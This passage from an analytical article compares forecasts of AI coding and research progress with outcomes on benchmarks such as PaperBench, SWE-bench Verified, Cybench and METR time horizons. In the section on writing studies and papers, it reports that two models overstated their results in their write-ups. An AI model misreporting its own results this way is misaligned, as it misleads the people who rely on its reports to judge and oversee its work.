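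Two well-known benchmarks test parts of this, and one of them, CORE-Bench, is clearly too easy. Researchers at Princeton University published it in 2024. An agent gets the code and data from a published paper and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. At first, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, after people corrected some grading errors, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

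This is a real achievement, since research code often comes with missing instructions and outdated software. But the agent doesn't have to decide which claims matter, design extra experiments or write a report. And many of the papers are from medicine and social science, not machine learning.

OpenAI's PaperBench, published in April 2025, is harder than the survey's task. An agent must replicate one of 20 papers from ICML, one of the conferences whose authors took the survey, and write all the code without looking at the original code. The papers' authors helped break the replications down into 8,316 requirements across the 20 papers. Each requirement tests whether the code is right, whether it runs, or whether the results match the paper.

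The score is a weighted average. Suppose correct code is worth 40% of the marks for a paper, running it 20%, and matching the results 40%. An agent that writes half of the code correctly but never gets it to run would score 20%. The early agents similarly earned most of their marks for writing code and few for reproducing results.

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 27%, while people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, using the best of three attempts. Even they fell well short of a full replication in that time.

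These model scores are too old to show what AI can do now, because the best models' time horizons have since grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours. Agents also do best on well-defined tasks, and replicating a paper is fairly well defined because the paper describes the method and gives the expected numbers.

It may still take longer than 27 hours. A team of students can spend several weeks on one report, partly because they are learning the subject as they go. Some papers also need more computing power than a student, or an agent with a fixed budget, could afford.

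The survey doesn't specify whether the system must be able to replicate any paper it is given. Participants in the challenge choose their own papers and can avoid those that are expensive to replicate. A system that could replicate only papers that are cheap to reproduce and have good public code would meet the standard in many cases, but it's unclear whether most respondents would have counted it.

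The ban on human input also conflicts slightly with the standard. The challenge encouraged participants to contact the original authors, and its report template had a section for describing what they discussed. An AI that emailed the authors about a missing setting would follow good practice but break the survey's rule. It would have to find the setting by experiment instead, which could be much slower.

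A simple, direct test would be to give agents a selection of recent papers, have them write reports without help, and mix those reports with human ones for the challenge's usual reviewers to judge. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so the milestone has no date. If agents passed today, they would be about nine years ahead of the researchers' 50% date, the largest gap of the four tasks.

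### A study and a paper

In the hardest of the five tasks, the system gets one sentence describing a research question. It has to carry out a study and write a paper that one of the field's top conferences could accept.

That standard is less reliable than it looks, because reviewers often disagree. In 2021, the NeurIPS conference gave about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence of quality, and a lab that submitted many mediocre papers would eventually get one accepted.

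AI has come close. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. But workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and people had picked the three from a larger number. Later that year, the startup Intology announced that ACL, the main conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people had prepared the figures and tidied the formatting.

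More recent tests suggest that agents fall short in research judgement rather than programming. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions that human researchers had already studied in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, describes a similar failure. Two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments trying to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, a serious fault in a system that is supposed to write papers without human checking.

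## Did other forecasters predict coding progress better?

Other forecasters predicted coding scores fairly well one year ahead. Over longer spans they tended to underestimate how fast progress would be, as the machine learning researchers had in 2016. None of them seems to have forecast anything like the Python milestone before Codex came out, so we can't tell whether they would have beaten the researchers on that question. We can judge them only on later, more measurable questions.

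### Contest problems on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction. On June 18, 2021, a few weeks before OpenAI described Codex, the site opened a forecast called *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems*. The AI has to solve the problems on its first try.

Barnett and Besiroglu's *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* proposed nearly the same test in 2022. Under its terms, a model or group of models must solve more than 80% of the competition problems in APPS, where Codex had solved 0.02%. Each program must pass every test case, and nobody may use the test cases to choose the best of several attempts.

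In 2025 the community expected this to happen in 2027:

| Date of the prediction | Median | Middle half of the probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2029 | 139 |
| July 2025 | April 5, 2027 | July 2025 to November 2029 | 140 |
| October 2025 | May 26, 2027 | September 2025 to February 2030 | 141 |

The median moved seven weeks later between July and October, but only one more forecaster joined, so the change probably reflects the passing of time more than new opinions. In October, a quarter of the probability was on dates before September 27, which had already passed. Some of the forecasts must have been out of date, unless the forecasters thought an AI had already succeeded.

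They would have had a case, because OpenAI's models had just solved all 12 problems at the 2025 university finals. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the models solved 11 problems on the first try (92%) and needed nine submissions for the hardest. Twelve problems are too few to show that the true first-try rate is above 80%, since a system with a rate of 80% would do at least that well about 27% of the time. More evidence came in 2026, when an OpenAI system beat every human entrant in a contest on the Japanese site AtCoder, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

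If the 2025 finals count, the October median was about 20 months too late, and the Metaculus community was predicting something that had happened the month before. The researchers surveyed in 2022 did much the same with the Python milestone. But some Metaculus users may have been forecasting when someone would publish a high enough score on APPS itself, which could take much longer because AI companies now mostly report results on other tests.

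Metaculus users have also overestimated progress. In Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), 15 forecasters expected a score of 90% by about January 7, 2026. A week before that date, the best score was about 81%.

A much larger group of 489 people answered *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). Their final forecast was a 1% chance, and no AI won. That was correct but not very informative, because forecasting gets much easier as the deadline approaches.

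### One year ahead: the AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, surveyed people from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, asking them to predict the best scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarised the answers of 421 respondents. A year later, Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

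Three of the benchmarks involve coding or engineering:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs | 55% at first | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 40 problems from computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code an AI starts with and 1 is the score of an expert's solution.

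The median respondent was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, nearly exact on RE-Bench and far too pessimistic about Cybench. A forecast of no progress would have been much less accurate, missing by 26 points on SWE-bench Verified and 47 on Cybench.

Some of those who expected a high score on SWE-bench Verified argued that AI companies work especially hard on that benchmark. Others argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty tasks were to blame, because other analyses suggested that only 5–10% of the tasks had errors, and the models it had tested had together solved 87% of them.

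OpenAI's audit the following month makes faulty tasks a more likely explanation. By its count, a model could score 88% only by passing every sound task and about a quarter of the faulty ones. The 87% figure is compatible with this because it pools many models, and each could have passed a faulty task by luck or from memory. The respondents may have predicted AI's ability almost correctly but misjudged the benchmark.

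The error on Cybench is also partly excusable. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. Adding that to the correct starting score gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of attracting scrutiny.

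Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 87% of these ranges contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench. This is limited evidence that people had a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty, because all 146 people who gave a usable range for SWE-bench Verified were predicting the same number. One surprising result could have made most of them look overconfident.

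The AI Futures Project was further off on SWE-bench Verified. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the best score reaches 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project's own review, puts the actual best score at 74.5%, but it also found that METR's time horizons for coding were roughly on pace with the scenario.

The 2026 survey closed on January 25 and has no results yet, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has published predictions that we can check early. On January 14 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Within weeks she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". By November Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original figure. The match may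 be partly luck, because METR had switched to a harder set of tasks in the meantime.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. The superforecasters are people who predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests.

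In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that regularly adds new programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

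On a set of only 15 problems, AI appears to have made five years of expected progress in a few weeks. The forecast for 2026 amounts to two correct answers and the forecast for 2030 to five. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2's five correct answers were a real improvement, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 62%. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but this result is too imprecise to show by how many years.

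In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The longest was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

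The experts' forecast implies the horizon would double about every seven months. METR had estimated that rate in 2025 from several years of data, but 50% horizons had since been doubling about every four months. If the 80% horizon grew that fast from April, it would pass six hours by the end of the year. The experts may have trusted the long-run trend, or assumed the recent faster growth would not last.

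They also thought that AI would not reach an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the general public 2037.

### The objection to the panel's wording

Another of the panel's forecasts drew criticism in November 2025. The institute had described three scenarios for 2030. In the slowest, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. In the fastest, it outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the fastest scenario a 23% chance.

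However, the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. Figures from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, help to show how different the two can be. Suppose you think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. You expect 90% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to vote for it even if it doesn't. The average share of votes you should expect is:

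0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute corrected its description of the result. The error affects one of the 18 questions in that report, but not the forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro or the time horizon, because forecasters answered those questions directly with a score, a length or a year.

Bouchard also complained that even the slowest scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have pushed people toward faster forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slowest scenario had already happened. As with Codex, people who disagree about what AI can do today will give different dates even if they expect the same rate of progress.

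### Why the groups are hard to rank

It would be unfair to conclude from these results that the AI Digest respondents are better forecasters than the researchers:

| Forecasters | What they predicted | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2016 | The Python milestone | 8 to 10 years | Codex came 3 to 5 years early |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Over 80% of contest problems at the first try | About 2 years | Probably too late |
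| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | SWE-bench Verified score | 1 year | 7 points too high |
| AI Digest respondents, 2024–25 | Cybench score | 1 year | 20 points too low |
| Panel experts, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro score for 2030 | 5 years | A model reached it within weeks, on 15 problems |

The researchers had the hardest job, because in 2016 they had to guess when somebody would find a method that worked. By the end of 2024 the method was well known. AI Digest gave its respondents a recent score and asked them to estimate how much it would rise in 12 months.

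The respondents were also unusual, because AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast, even without special insight. But optimism about the long run doesn't seem to have helped here. Across all five of the survey's benchmarks, including two that were not about coding, people who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than the others, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

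Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks the groups using forecasts about AI in general over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. His ranking may not hold for coding, because the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on the eight-hour question.

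After allowing for all this, one-year forecasts of coding progress still erred in both directions, while longer-range forecasts by researchers, Metaculus users and panel experts mostly underestimated it. This pattern comes from a handful of forecasts, several of which concern the same surge in ability since 2024, so it could partly reflect one unusually fast period.

### Is a benchmark score a better target than a described task?

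A benchmark score gives forecasters a known starting point and a result that is easier to agree on, while the result for a described task can depend on one person's judgement. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, 146 people traded on *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* The original definition listed what such an AI would do, such as editing code, writing tests and discussing requirements with managers. Coding agents could already do much of that in 2025, but the market resolved to "No" after its creator's clarifications had brought in a different standard, whether AI could fully replace entry-level coders.

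But interpreting benchmark results also takes judgement. During the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count the score because it was the best of five attempts, while Epoch AI listed it as the starting score for later respondents. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems in the original question. Barnett later commented that incorrect programs can pass the tests in APPS, which he had missed when he chose the benchmark for his bet.

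Time horizons also depend on how the analyst fits the curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), another reasonable fit could give recent models 80% horizons up to twice as long. If that applies to the Mythos preview, its horizon could have been about six hours, far above what the experts expected for the end of the year.

A precise score can also fail to measure what people want to know. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites METR's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about eight when project maintainers, rather than automatic tests, judge its code. Companies can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can check, so models may improve faster at those tasks than at the rest of a programmer's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue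 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the central question is how far those gains carry over to other work.

Benchmarks are therefore better for measuring who forecasts well, while described tasks are better for learning what people think AI will be able to do. A question could combine both strengths by using a fixed set of real coding jobs, limiting the number of attempts, and having maintainers judge the results without knowing who wrote the code.

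To score such forecasts, someone would also have to promise to run the test when the date arrives. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark introductory problems* (2022) asked for a forecast for each year up to 2025. The median forecast was 11.9% for one year, when the result was 7.1%, and 42.5% for another, when the result was 54.5%. The last part was due to resolve on December 31, 2025, but was still unresolved six months later.
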